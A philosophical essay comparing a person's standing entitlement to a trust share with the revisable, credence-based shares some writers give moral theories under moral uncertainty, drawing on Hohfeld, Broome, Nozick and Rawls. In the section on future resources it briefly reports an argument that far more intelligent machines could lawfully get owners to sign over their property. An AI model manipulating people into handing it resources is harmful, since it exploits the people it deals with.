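# Standing Entitlements of Persons and Revisable Shares of Moral Theories

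## Dividing resources among people and among moral theories

Philosophers and economists have long asked how several people should divide something that each of them wants. A smaller literature asks how one person should use her resources when she finds more than one moral theory plausible. A moral theory here is a set of claims about what is right or good that ranks her options. Some writers on this second question borrow an answer from the first and give each theory a share. A person's share and a theory's share may be the same percentage of the same sum, but they seem to differ in what happens to them when somebody changes her mind.

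Suppose a trustee pays out a fund of 100 units in two instalments of 50. She owes 60% of every payment to Ana and 40% to Ben, so Ana receives 30 units from the first instalment and Ben receives 20. Ana favours a moral theory, T1, on which money does the most good when it pays for health care for poor people alive today. On a rival theory, T2, protecting future generations matters more.

Cora has a fund of the same size, which arrives in the same two instalments, and nobody else has any claim on it. She cannot decide between T1 and T2. Her credence, or degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. She divides her spending in proportion to these credences, so 30 units of the first instalment go to health care and 20 to future generations.

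Before the second instalment arrives, a philosopher publishes an argument that lowers everyone's credence in T1 to 0.3. The trustee still owes Ana 30 of the next 50 units, and would be in default if she paid Ana only 15 on the ground that Ana's theory had lost support. But Cora's rule now gives T1 15 units and T2 35. Over the whole fund, T1 and T2 receive 45 and 55 units, while Ana and Ben receive 60 and 40.

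Ana also reads the argument and comes to accept T2. She still owns her 30 units but now spends them on future generations. If Ben does the same with his 20, health care gets nothing from the trust's second instalment, which is less than it gets from Cora. A change of opinion can thus redirect all of the trust's money without changing how much each person owns. Nothing in Cora's fund corresponds to this, because T1's share is just the part of her money that she uses as T1 recommends. Once she uses that money otherwise, no share remains for anyone to hold.

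### Moral uncertainty

Cora faces moral uncertainty. She may know every relevant fact about what her money would do and still not know what she ought to do with it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the nets do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Catholic theologians argued over similar problems from the sixteenth century on, but the modern literature is small and mostly recent.

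The question in that literature is not which theory is true. It is what a rational and morally conscientious person would choose, given her credences. Some philosophers, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson among them, doubt that this question has an answer of its own; for them Cora simply ought to do whatever the true theory requires, whether or not she can tell what that is. Those who do think it has an answer need two pieces of vocabulary. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. And a person hedges when she acts on several theories because she is unsure which is true, as Cora does when she divides her instalment. (Exact credences such as 0.6 are a convenience. Real people's confidence is vaguer, and MacAskill and colleagues do not suppose otherwise.)

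### Three ways to spend the instalment

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor with the same credences as Cora, and its figures fit her first instalment. On T1, a unit spent on health care does five times as much good as a unit spent on future generations, and on T2 the ratio is reversed.

Cora could act on the theory she finds most probable and ignore the other. Under this approach, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, all 50 units would go to health care. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, remarks that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory requires.

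Or she could maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring every option by each theory, averaging the scores with her credences as weights, and picking the option with the highest average. If she spends *h* of the 50 units on health care, the score is 5*h* + (50 − *h*) = 50 + 4*h* by T1 and *h* + 5(50 − *h*) = 250 − 4*h* by T2. The weighted average is

0.6(50 + 4*h*) + 0.4(250 − 4*h*) = 130 + 0.8*h*,

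which keeps rising until *h* reaches 50. Again everything goes to health care.

Cora in fact split the money proportionally, giving each theory a share equal to her credence in it. The differences between the three rules are clearer when the case varies. The middle column of the table doubles all of T2's scores, so that more is at stake if T2 is true. The last column restores the original scores and lowers Cora's credence in T1 to 0.3.

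| Units to health care / future generations | Credence 0.6 in T1 | Credence 0.6, T2's scores doubled | Credence 0.3 in T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| Proportional split | 30 / 20 | 30 / 20 | 15 / 35 |

Under all three rules, T1 loses some or all of what it had when the new argument arrives, so the contrast with Ana does not depend on favoring proportional splits. But under the two rules that don't split proportionally, T1 has either everything or nothing, so "share" is a strained word for what it has.

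My Favourite Theory has trouble with the middle column. A person who is only slightly more confident in one theory will follow it even where the choice is trivial on that theory and grave on the other. The rule's result also depends on how one counts theories, as MacAskill and colleagues point out. Suppose Cora notices that T1 comes in two versions, which differ on some remote question but agree about health care, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite theory is now T2, at 0.4, and all the money moves away from health care because of a distinction that is irrelevant to how she should spend it. A proportional split is unaffected, since each version of T1 accounts for 15 units of health care spending and the total is still 30.

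Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, defended the rule by arguing that it yields consistent choices over time and avoids comparing amounts of value across theories, which they thought arbitrary. Gustafsson has since given the rule up because of a case that, like Cora's, involves a new argument. He imagines someone with credence 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, who knows that a new paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which one. After reading it, she must choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory she then favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she must choose the bold option whichever theory the paper favours. If T1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper favours T1, so the bold plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 in expectation. The same calculation holds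 if T2 is true. The safe plan is worth 4 either way. She can therefore see in advance that the rule will do worse in expectation according to both theories. Each calculation uses only one theory's values, so this strong objection does not depend on the comparisons that Gustafsson and Torpman thought arbitrary.

The case for maximising expected choiceworthiness rests mostly on an analogy with ordinary risk. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is wondering whether to eat chicken. She is sure she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. It would be odd if she had to settle which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, so they conclude that both kinds should go into the same calculation.

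The calculation needs a common scale, however, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant resist the analogy on this point in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. Outcomes at a casino table are all in dollars, but moral theories don't come with a way to convert one theory's units into another's. Some theories share hardly any concepts, since one may deal only in prohibitions and permissions and another only in better and worse outcomes. Cora's result depends on how the theories' scores are scaled against each other. If T2's scores are multiplied by any number above 1.5, the maximiser moves all 50 units from health care to future generations. MacAskill and his co-authors believe that comparisons between theories are often meaningful and offer a method for cases where they aren't, but the dispute is still open.

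A proportional split requires only credences, and it also has the support of intuition and some large-scale practice. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which assigned portions of their money to different "worldviews". These worldviews mix moral opinions with factual ones, so they are only loosely comparable to moral theories. Practice of this kind may also be only a habit. People who choose among investment funds tend to spread their savings evenly over whatever is on the menu, so they end up mostly in bonds if it lists four bond funds and one stock fund. Lloyd raises this worry himself, but his answer rests on his own report that his intuition about the moral case survives reflection far better than any parallel intuition about ordinary risk.

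A 30/20 division also doesn't have to come from a rule about shares. Suppose that, according to each theory, only its own cause matters, and the good done there grows with the logarithm of the money spent, on a scale common to both theories. A maximiser with Cora's credences then maximises 0.6 log *h* + 0.4 log(50 − *h*), which gives *h* = 30. She has divided the money in proportion to her credences without assuming that either theory was due anything. With most other curves, the division would not match her credences.

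### From shares to owners

Although a split can come about in that way, its advocates speak of owners, partly because the plain version of the rule sometimes gives terrible advice. Lloyd gives an example with 100 units to spend, two theories of equal credence and three goods to buy. Each unit of X counts 10 on one theory and −10 on the other, Z is the reverse, and Y counts 9 on both. A proportional split buys 50 units of X and 50 of Z, which totals 0 on either theory. Spending everything on Y totals 900 on either. Two people who held these theories and had 50 units each would see this and agree to buy only Y.

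The advocates therefore imagine a bargainer for each theory, a "theory-agent" who is certain of that theory and wants what it recommends. The real decision-maker does what these bargainers would agree on. But a bargain needs a starting point, which specifies what each party can do if the talks fail. Kaczmarek and his co-authors supply one by giving each theory-agent a share of the money equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. Each agent is "initially entitled" to its share and can always spend it alone. Bargaining therefore starts from the proportional split and stays there if no deal would help both sides. Lloyd's own Property Rights Theory has the same structure. He draws it from the economics of scarcity. With unlimited money, Cora could satisfy both T1 and T2, and her problem would disappear, as would the problem of dividing goods in a society.

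The model is harder to apply when there is no resource to divide. Suppose someone has credence 0.1 in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. She can only push him or not, so she cannot give the theory a tenth share. One proposal is to hold a lottery in which each theory-agent's chance of deciding equals the credence in that theory. One of the three co-authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

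Even when the resource is money, theory-agents are "owners" and "entitled" only within the model. Outside it, Cora owns all 100 units. Ana would not recognise a theory-agent's holding as ownership, because Lloyd sets the endowments by Cora's credences at the time of choice. If those credences change, a theory-agent can lose half its property without selling it, giving it away or doing anything wrong.

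### Resources of the future

The gap between Ana's 30 units and T1's 15 matters little when only 50 units are at stake, but it matters a lot when the fund is very large and the division lasts. Several writers have begun to discuss how people should divide the resources of the future, meaning land, energy and matter beyond Earth, and control over them. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay in the *Better Futures* collection from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-term future, the solar system alone might offer a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and almost everything that anyone will ever use lies further out.

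Most of this has no owner yet, which is one reason an early division might last. According to the same essay, a country or company with a brief technological lead could seize resources in the solar system and then outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Later generations who disliked the outcome would have little unclaimed matter left to correct it with. *Better Futures* also gives two more general reasons why arrangements might persist. People may gain greater control over what comes after them, and there may be fewer of the upheavals that have undone past arrangements.

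Nobody can be confident about what will happen to today's property claims. *On owning galaxies* argues that they probably would not survive the arrival of far more intelligent machines, which could find a lawful way to make the owners sign everything over. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* addresses the opposite concern, criticizing a scenario in which today's distribution of wealth becomes permanent rights over galaxies.

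The future could be divided in either of the ways described at the start of this section. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy and decide what to do with it. This is Ana and Ben's arrangement on a much larger scale. If the owners changed their moral views, they would use their galaxies differently but still own them. If a single authority controlled all the galaxies and hedged by dividing them among the moral theories it found plausible, it would be in Cora's position, and each new argument would give it a reason to change the allocation.

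It is unclear whether Ana's share differs in kind from T1's or is only slower to change. A tax or a debt might reduce Ana's share, and Cora may have good practical reasons not to revise her plans every time she reads a paper, so the difference may be one of degree. But the trustee owes the 30 units to somebody, and it is not obvious that Cora owes T1 anything, which suggests a difference in kind.

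## What it is to have a standing entitlement

Ana's 60% of the trust is a standing entitlement, which is a claim to a resource that lasts until its holder gives it up or a recognised ground ends it. A claim here is a moral demand that one person has on another, who owes her a matching duty. The usual tools for analysing such demands come from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who noticed that people, including lawyers, use the word "right" for four different things.

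### Hohfeld's four positions

A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is just the absence of a duty. Somebody who finds a shell on the beach may pick it up because she has no duty to leave it there. This is weak protection. Feinberg (1977) points out in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* that a person can be at liberty to have something while everybody else is at liberty to stop her. A claim adds a duty on someone else's part. Hohfeld's example, quoted in notes on his work from Pomona College, is a landowner's right that another man stay off his land. Hohfeld treats this right as equivalent to the other man's duty to the owner to stay off it.

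Powers and immunities concern changes to liberties and claims. A ship's captain has a power over a sailor because she can give him a new duty by ordering him to scrub the deck. A person has an immunity when others lack such a power over her. In many countries, civil servants have an immunity against dismissal when a new government takes office.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* uses all four positions to analyse ownership of a computer, and the same analysis fits Ana's 30 units.

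| Position | What it means | In Ana's share | What others have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | She has no duty not to do something | She may spend the 30 units on health care, or on something else | No claim that she spend them differently |
| Claim | Someone has a duty to her | The trustee must pay her; after that, everyone must leave the money alone | A duty |
| Power | She can change her own or another's position | She can waive her claim, sell it or give it away | A liability: their duties change when she acts |
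| Immunity | Others cannot change her position | Neither Ben nor the trustee can cancel her claim or transfer it | No power over her claim |

Ana could lose some of these and still have a share worth having. If the deed forbade her to sell or give away her future payments, she would lose a power but still be due 30 units. If it required her to spend the money on health care, she would lose a liberty. Suppose instead that the deed let the trustee reset the percentages at will. At the first instalment, Ana would still have a claim to 30 units and the trustee would still have a duty to pay them. But when the philosopher's argument appeared, the trustee could lower Ana's percentage to 30 and pay her 15 units without defaulting. Ana's claim makes it wrong to pay her less than she is due, and her immunity stops the trustee from first reducing what she is due. The difference between Ana's 30 units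 and T1's 15 in the second instalment is therefore due entirely to her immunity.

A dishonest trustee can still transfer only 15 units and keep the rest, but the immunity means she can't reduce her obligation to 15. An immunity isn't worth much, though, unless it protects something. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a city council that has no power to award you a pension. By Hohfeld's definition, you have an immunity against receiving one from the council, but it would be odd to call this a right.

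Immunities also have limits. A computer's owner has an immunity against her neighbours, but the state may still be able to take the computer as evidence in a criminal case. Likewise, Ana's share can be taxable and still be protected from the trustee's changes of opinion. But Cora has full power over her own spending plan, so whatever T1 has under that plan has no such protection from her changes of opinion.

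### Duties to someone in particular

A claim in Hohfeld's sense always comes with a directed duty, meaning a duty that one party owes to another. Many duties are not directed. An affluent person may have a duty to give some of her money to charity without owing it to any particular recipient. If she gives nothing, she acts wrongly but may wrong nobody. A trustee who pays Ana only 15 units acts wrongly and also wrongs Ana. Ana can demand the missing money, and the trustee should apologise to her. Ben may disapprove of what the trustee did, but he is in no position to forgive it.

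The person who loses most is not always the person wronged. If Ana had meant to give her 30 units to a clinic, the clinic's patients might suffer far more from the underpayment than she would, even though the trustee's duty was to her. A man whose wife holds a winning lottery ticket has a strong interest in the payout, but only she has a right to it. This separation is open to dispute. Nicolas Cornell has argued that one can wrong people to whom one had no directed duty, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a duty is owed to someone because she has control over it or because of her interests.

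The direction of a duty is also different from its weight. As Gopal Sreenivasan notes, Hohfeld's definition of a claim specifies who owes what to whom but not how strong the duty is. A debt of one unit is owed to the lender just as truly as a debt of a thousand, though a weaker reason would justify paying it late. So a standing entitlement need not be strong. It could be a claim to a trivial sum that gives way in any serious emergency but that the debtor cannot cancel by changing their mind.

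### Broome on claims and fairness

John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) uses directed duties to explain what it is to divide a good fairly. There can be many reasons to give someone a good, for instance that she would enjoy it or that other people would benefit. Broome calls a reason a "claim" only if it is a duty owed to her. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* illustrates the difference with a man who needs an onion for his dinner. He may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped in the past, but hardly anyone else owes him an onion, even though one from anyone would do him the same good.

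Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A claim's strength is distinct from its size. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) show this with a debtor who owes 20 to one lender and 60 to another but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, because he promised to repay each lender, but they differ in size. He should pay 10 and 30, so that each lender gets back half.

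The trustee would be in the same position if she carelessly lost 10 of the 50 units before the second payment. Ana is due 30 and Ben 20, so proportional satisfaction gives them 24 and 16, which is 80% each. Broome's principle would be satisfied equally well if they received 12 and 8, or nothing, because he thinks fairness is only about how people are treated relative to each other. He also thinks that claims should be satisfied, but as a separate moral requirement. Wintein and Heilmann think this requirement is part of fairness, and that a lender who isn't fully repaid has been treated unfairly however the other lenders fared. A standing entitlement needs the requirement whether or not it is part of fairness, because Ana is still owed 6 units after the trustee has divided what was left as fairly as she could.

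Some claims do depend on comparison. In another of Wintein and Heilmann's cases, two partners worked on a project, one for a day a week and the other for three, and the result is worth 20. Neither partner, considered alone, has a claim to any particular sum. They are jointly owed the 20, and since one partner's claim is three times as strong, they should get 5 and 15. Broome's principle applies here because the days worked measure how much of the result each partner is owed. Cora's proportional split uses the same arithmetic with credences in place of days, but applying the principle to it would take a further argument from how likely she thinks T1 is to be true, which is 0.6, to a duty owed to someone.

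When a good can't be divided, Broome recommends a lottery in some cases. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, tossing a coin gives them equal chances but still treats them unequally in one respect, since only one gets the dose. Giving it to neither would be fairer. Piller describes children who would rather miss a Sunday outing than risk a sibling winning a draw over where the family goes. On Broome's theory, they have a valid point about fairness. But fairness is only one consideration, and a doctor should still treat one of the patients because the benefit outweighs the loss of fairness. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome 1998) uses the same reasoning to argue that a coin toss is the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five without tossing it.

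Brad Hooker objects to the idea that unequal claims call for weighted lotteries. Suppose one person needs the medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, and that a life matters a thousand times as much. Hooker can't see why fairness should give the second person even one chance in a thousand. Piller partly agrees. He argues that when claims are very unequal, Broome's theory favours satisfying the stronger one outright, because it would be so unfair if the weaker one were satisfied instead. But Hooker's view also gives the weaker claimant no chance when the other's claim is only slightly stronger, which seems harsh. The proposal to let theory-agents draw lots for control of a runaway trolley has the form of a weighted lottery, but Broome's rationale applies to it only if theory-agents have claims.

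### Desert, need and expectation

Broome allows claims to come from many sources, including needs, property rights and debts of gratitude. Not all of these produce standing entitlements, and people often fail to distinguish between the different sources.

Suppose Ben nursed the founder of the trust through a long illness while Ana never visited, and that Ben is now poor and Ana is rich. He probably deserves more of the money than she does, and he certainly needs it more. The trustee still owes him 40%. The trustee might think the founder's choice regrettable, and Ana might give Ben part of her share, but neither his merit nor his poverty changes the deed. Desert depends on what a person has done or what she is like, and need depends on what she lacks. An entitlement depends on an event that gives her a claim, such as a promise or a gift, so the person with the best claim may be neither deserving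 nor needy.

A legitimate expectation is closer to an entitlement. Suppose that for ten years the trustee has added 2 units of her own money to Ben's payment each winter, and has told him he can count on it. If she stops without warning after he has signed a lease, he has a fair complaint. Perhaps she owes him notice, or help with the rent he can't now pay. But it doesn't follow that she owes him 2 units every winter for life, as she would if she had signed that income over to him.

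A person can also acquire an entitlement through desert or need. A prize committee may owe the prize to the best entrant, and a public health service may owe treatment to whoever is ill. In each case, the rule gives the person a claim against a particular body because of their merit or need.

### How entitlements end, and what outlasts an emergency

Ana can end her own entitlement by abandoning it or by transferring it to Ben, in which case the trustee owes the duty to him. She can also waive a single payment and keep her claim to the next, much as someone who invites a neighbour in permits one visit and still owns the house. Some rights may be impossible for their holder to waive, and many people think the right not to be enslaved is one. A person can also lose a right against her will. Christopher Wellman, for example, argues that punishment is permissible because a wrongdoer forfeits her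 right against hard treatment. A state can also expropriate property from an owner who has neither agreed nor done anything wrong.

In an emergency, someone may be justified in acting against an entitlement that still holds. Feinberg describes a backpacker caught in the mountains by a sudden blizzard. He breaks the window of a locked cabin, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks he is surely justified, even though the cabin clearly belongs to someone else. In Judith Thomson's terms, the backpacker infringes the owner's right, because he acts against it, but he does not violate it, because that would require acting against it wrongly.

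What he has to do afterwards suggests that the right was there all along. In a similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a starving man takes a pie from a window sill, and it seems he should apologise to the owner and pay if he can. In a legal counterpart, *Vincent et al. v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a ship's master kept his vessel moored to a dock during a storm, and it pounded against the dock and damaged it. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the dock's owner could recover the cost from the shipowner, even though prudent seamanship had required the master to stay.

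Other philosophers, known as specificationists, read these cases differently. They think that every right has its exceptions built in, so the owner of the pie never had a right against starving people in the first place. Thomson and Feinberg reply that nobody could ever list all the exceptions, and that such a right could not explain who should prevail in a dispute, since one would have to settle the dispute before knowing what the right was. Thomson adds that specificationists have no account of why the starving man should pay. That last point seems to me less decisive than the others

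A specificationist can say that the owner's right required two things from the start, that others leave the pie alone unless they are starving and that they pay for it if they are. On this reading too, the payment goes to the owner because it is due to him. If the trustee diverted Ana's 30 units to fight an epidemic, Ana could accept that this was justified and still ask for her money back. When Cora moves 15 units away from T1, she has no debt to settle later.

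### Mistaken titles and changing needs

The strongest objection to the contrast is that people's shares also change with the evidence. If a court finds that someone forged a page of the trust deed, and that the genuine page gives Ana only 30%, the trustee will pay her 15 of the next 50 units and Ben 35. Cora gives T1 and T2 the same amounts after the new argument.

The two cases differ over the first instalment, however. If the genuine deed always gave Ana 30%, she was due 15 units then and received 30, so she owes Ben 15. Once she has repaid him, they have 30 and 70 units from the whole fund, whereas T1 and T2 have 45 and 55. (Legal systems often limit such repayments, for instance when many years have passed or the recipient spent the money in good faith.) The correction reaches back to the first payment because the court discovered that Ana's claim had been smaller than everyone believed,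 rather than reducing it. Cora has nothing to correct, because she spent the first instalment as her rule then required.

In a harder version of the objection, it is uncertain who holds the title. One will leaves the whole fund to Ana, and another leaves it all to Ben. The trustee has credence 0.6 that Ana's is genuine and has to pay before a court can decide, so she might well hedge by paying Ana 30 and Ben 20. If a handwriting test then lowers her credence to 0.3, she might pay Ana 15 and Ben 35 next time. The amount Ana receives now follows the trustee's credences exactly as the amount T1 receives follows Cora's.

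But what Ana receives no longer shows what she owns. One of the two people is owed all 100 units, so neither is owed a 60% share. If Ana's will proves genuine, she can ask Ben for the 55 units he received. The trustee's credences were her best estimate of who had a claim to the units. That claim existed independently of her estimate, which could be wrong.

Cora's credences are also estimates of something independent, namely which theory is true. If moral theories are true or false at all, T1 did not become less true when the philosopher published. So both cases contain a fixed fact and shifting evidence about it, but in the trust the fact settles who is owed the money, while in Cora's case it settles how she ought to use her own money. Her credence of 0.6 is what makes the hedging share 60%, and there is no separate amount owed to T1 that it was meant to estimate. If she had misjudged her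 evidence, the 60% would have been a mistake in her reasoning, not an underpayment.

Benefits that depend on need raise a different problem, because the claim itself changes. Suppose a public scheme pays 40 units a month to people who are too ill to work. When a recipient recovers, the payments stop, even though nobody has discovered an error. She can still have had a standing entitlement, because such an entitlement need not be to a fixed sum. She has a claim to 40 units for every month in which she is ill, and recovery is one of the grounds on which the scheme ends that claim. If an official learns in June that she recovered in January, her claim ended in January. If the official instead comes to believe that illness is a poor reason for giving people money, her claim is unchanged and the official must keep paying. The recipient's immunity is against the official and may not extend to the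 legislature, which could repeal the scheme.

Unlike the official, Cora is free to drop her rule. She could switch to maximising expected choiceworthiness tomorrow, and while that might be a mistake, her proportional rule gives nobody a claim that she keep to it. We leave out this difference if we say that T1 has a standing entitlement of the same kind, to whatever percentage matches Cora's credence, because the rule stays the same and only the amount varies.

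Suppose instead that the founder's deed had told the trustee to pay Ana and Ben in proportion to the trustee's own credences in T1 and T2. Ana's share would then fall to 15 units when the argument appeared, even without a forgery or a change in her needs. She would no longer be immune to the trustee's changes of opinion, and her payments would exactly match T1's. But she would still have a claim to the 15 units, so if the trustee sent her only 10, she could demand the other 5 or waive them.

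## Entitlement by history and distribution by pattern

Ana has a claim to 60% of the trust because the founder gave it to her. But the founder could give only what she owned, so Ana's claim also depends on how the founder got the money. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) bases a theory of justice on such histories. He argues that a person's property is justly hers if she got it in the right way, and that its size alone gives nobody else grounds for complaint.

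### Nozick's three principles

A principle of acquisition covers how someone comes to own something nobody owned before. A principle of transfer covers how she can pass it on, such as by gift or sale. A principle of rectification covers what should happen when someone breaks either of the other two. If these principles entitle everyone to what they hold, the distribution is just, however unequal.

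Nozick compares permitted transfers to rules of inference in logic. Permitted transfers from a just starting point yield only just holdings, just as valid inferences from true premises yield only true conclusions. He points out one difference, which is that the justice of holdings depends on what people actually did. A conclusion that follows from true premises is true even if nobody drew it, but a thief's victims' belongings don't become his because they could have given them to him.

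Rectification is especially hard to apply. Nozick thinks it would use the best estimate of what would have happened without the injustice, or an average over the possibilities. Suppose the founder of Ana's trust had cheated a business partner out of 40 units, which the partner would have invested and been equally likely to turn into 80 or 20. The average is 50, so the partner would have a claim to half of the 100-unit fund, and Ana's 60% share would fall from 60 units to 30. Nobody can make such estimates for wrongs that are centuries old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick was open to rough payments from groups whose members probably gained from past injustice to groups whose members probably lost.

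According to the same entry, Nozick's theory has a more basic gap. He never formulates his principles in detail or explains why particular acts, such as working on unowned land, should give anyone a title. He relies on his readers to agree that wanting a thing very much doesn't give someone a title to it.

### End-state and patterned principles

In many rival theories, it doesn't matter how people got what they have. Under an end-state principle, all that matters is who has how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three ways of distributing income among three people. The table shows all three, with the totals and lowest incomes added.

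| Distribution | A | B | C | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 8 |

A principle of maximum income selects distribution 2. An egalitarian principle and the difference principle of John Rawls (1921–2002), which selects the arrangement that is best for those who have least, both select distribution 1. Suppose that in distribution 2, A is B's slave and C is the overseer. In distribution 1, A has to work like a slave for one week a month, and in distribution 3 she is free. The figures alone are not enough to show which distribution is just. Rawls would rule out slavery on other grounds before comparing incomes, so the example counts against the difference principle only if that principle is applied on its own. An end-state principle would also rank the outcomes equally if the trustee swapped Ana's and Ben's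 percentages, since one person would still have 60% and another 40%.

Patterned principles require holdings to vary with some feature of people, such as merit, need or usefulness to society. Some are also historical. Distribution by merit is historical because merit depends on what a person has done, but distribution by IQ is not. Nozick's own principles produce no pattern, because people acquire things through wages, gambling, gifts, interest and luck. By this classification, Cora's proportional split is a patterned principle, because the shares must vary with credence.

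### How liberty upsets patterns

Nozick asks the reader to imagine that society has achieved whatever distribution she considers just, which he calls D1. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket to his team's home games. A million people attend over the season, each dropping a quarter into a box with his name on it. He ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has, and the result is a new distribution, D2. The argument has six steps:

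1. D1 is just.
2. If D1 is just, people are entitled to give away or exchange the shares they have under it.
3. The fans pay Chamberlain voluntarily, and third parties still have the same shares as before.
4. If a distribution arises from a just one through such transfers, it is also just.
5. So D2 is just.
6. But D2 does not fit the pattern that D1 fitted.

Justice therefore doesn't require the pattern. Anyone who insists on it must either stop the fans from paying or keep taking the money back. Nozick concedes that some very weak patterns might survive people's free choices, but he thinks no pattern with an egalitarian element would.

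The argument is meant to show that a defender of patterned distribution contradicts herself by giving people shares in the name of justice and then, also in the name of justice, interfering with what they do with them. It doesn't assume that liberty matters more than equality. The philosopher Hillel Steiner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joked that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

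### Objections to the premises

Thomas Nagel's objection bears on the second premise. In his review "Libertarianism without Foundations" (1975), he complained that Nozick simply assumes individuals have certain inviolable rights. Without that assumption, a share under D1 might come with limits on its transfer. The fans' dollars, for instance, could be theirs to spend subject to a tax on whoever receives them.

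Nozick replies by asking what the shares were for, if not to do something with. He adds that a strict pattern would let people spend their money on themselves but not on others, so even a gift within a family would disturb it. This is a good objection to banning transfers, but a weaker one to a tax that leaves the recipient most of the gift.

Mark Friedman's *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of* discusses Nagel's later foreword to a new edition of the book. Nagel now praised Nozick's account of how rights limit what others may do to a person, but still denied that the inviolable rights include an unlimited right to acquire and dispose of property. Friedman, a libertarian, finds this arbitrary. He argues that whatever it is about competent adults that protects their speech must also protect their decisions about their resources. But everyone can speak freely at once, whereas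 one person's ownership of a field takes away other people's liberty to use it, so the step from speech to property needs a further argument. Libertarians also cannot answer Nagel by saying that people who dislike redistribution should be free to leave with their property. An article in Mises Daily acknowledges that this would beg the question, because Nagel denies that people have property rights independent of society.

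In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen set out to refute Nozick's main argument against socialism. He rejected the claim that third parties lose nothing, arguing that what people can do with their shares depends partly on what others have. If Chamberlain used his winnings to buy most of the houses in a small town, a tenant there could have as much money as before and still be worse off. Nozick raises losses of this kind in a footnote, though Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) complains that he doesn't address them. He asks there whether anyone could object if the fans had used their own money in the same way, and says that envy gives nobody a claim of justice. But the tenant's objection isn't based on envy, and a million fans with a quarter each are unlikely to buy up a town together.

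Even the fans might prefer D1. Each of them contributes only a millionth of Chamberlain's gain, so a fan who cares a great deal about equality could reasonably buy a ticket while wishing that nobody did. Such fans might vote for a tax that let them watch basketball without creating a rich elite. Nozick doubts that people could preserve a pattern by voluntary restraint, since they would all have to want it, know which of their acts would upset it and coordinate with strangers. The last two difficulties count in favour of a tax, which would work without that knowledge or coordination. The first does not, because some fans will have no interest in equality, and the others' preferences don't explain why those fans, or Chamberlain, should have to pay for it.

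Cohen challenged the fourth premise with the example of a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one person's kitchen into a neighbour's, where the neighbour innocently mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin is not his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nozick never said that every step free of injustice transfers a title. A transfer presumably has to be voluntary and informed. This answers Cohen's example but raises the question of whether the fans are sufficiently informed, since they know that they are paying a quarter but may not have thought about the effect of a million quarters.

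Cohen also doubted that private property protects liberty at all. In *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, a draft written against Cohen, Freiman gives the example of staff forcibly removing someone who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket. A libertarian can say that the staff are protecting the owner's rights and so are not interfering with liberty in the sense that matters, but this argument depends on the owner being entitled to the stadium, which is what Nagel wanted Nozick to show.

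### Rawls on earning an entitlement

Rawls agreed that people are entitled to what they earn, but he thought the rules under which they earn it determine how much that is. He writes, "Entitlements are earned, and honored as the public system declares" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He applied principles of justice to a society's basic structure, which includes its property law, taxes and public services. The aim is to make the lifetime income of the worst-off as high as possible, without correcting the distribution after every basketball game. If the law taxes windfalls like Chamberlain's $250,000 at 70% and he knows this when he signs, he is entitled to $75,000 and was never entitled to the other $175,000.

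The same entry gives a libertarian rejoinder. Tastes, technology and opportunities change unpredictably, so a government that wants to do as well as possible for the worst-off must keep changing the rules, and each change will upset plans people made under the old ones. Rawls himself says that adjustments are always necessary. This is a real drawback, though its size depends on how the government makes the change. Chamberlain keeps everything he earned this season if the government raises the tax on next season's tickets, but not if it taxes money he has already banked.

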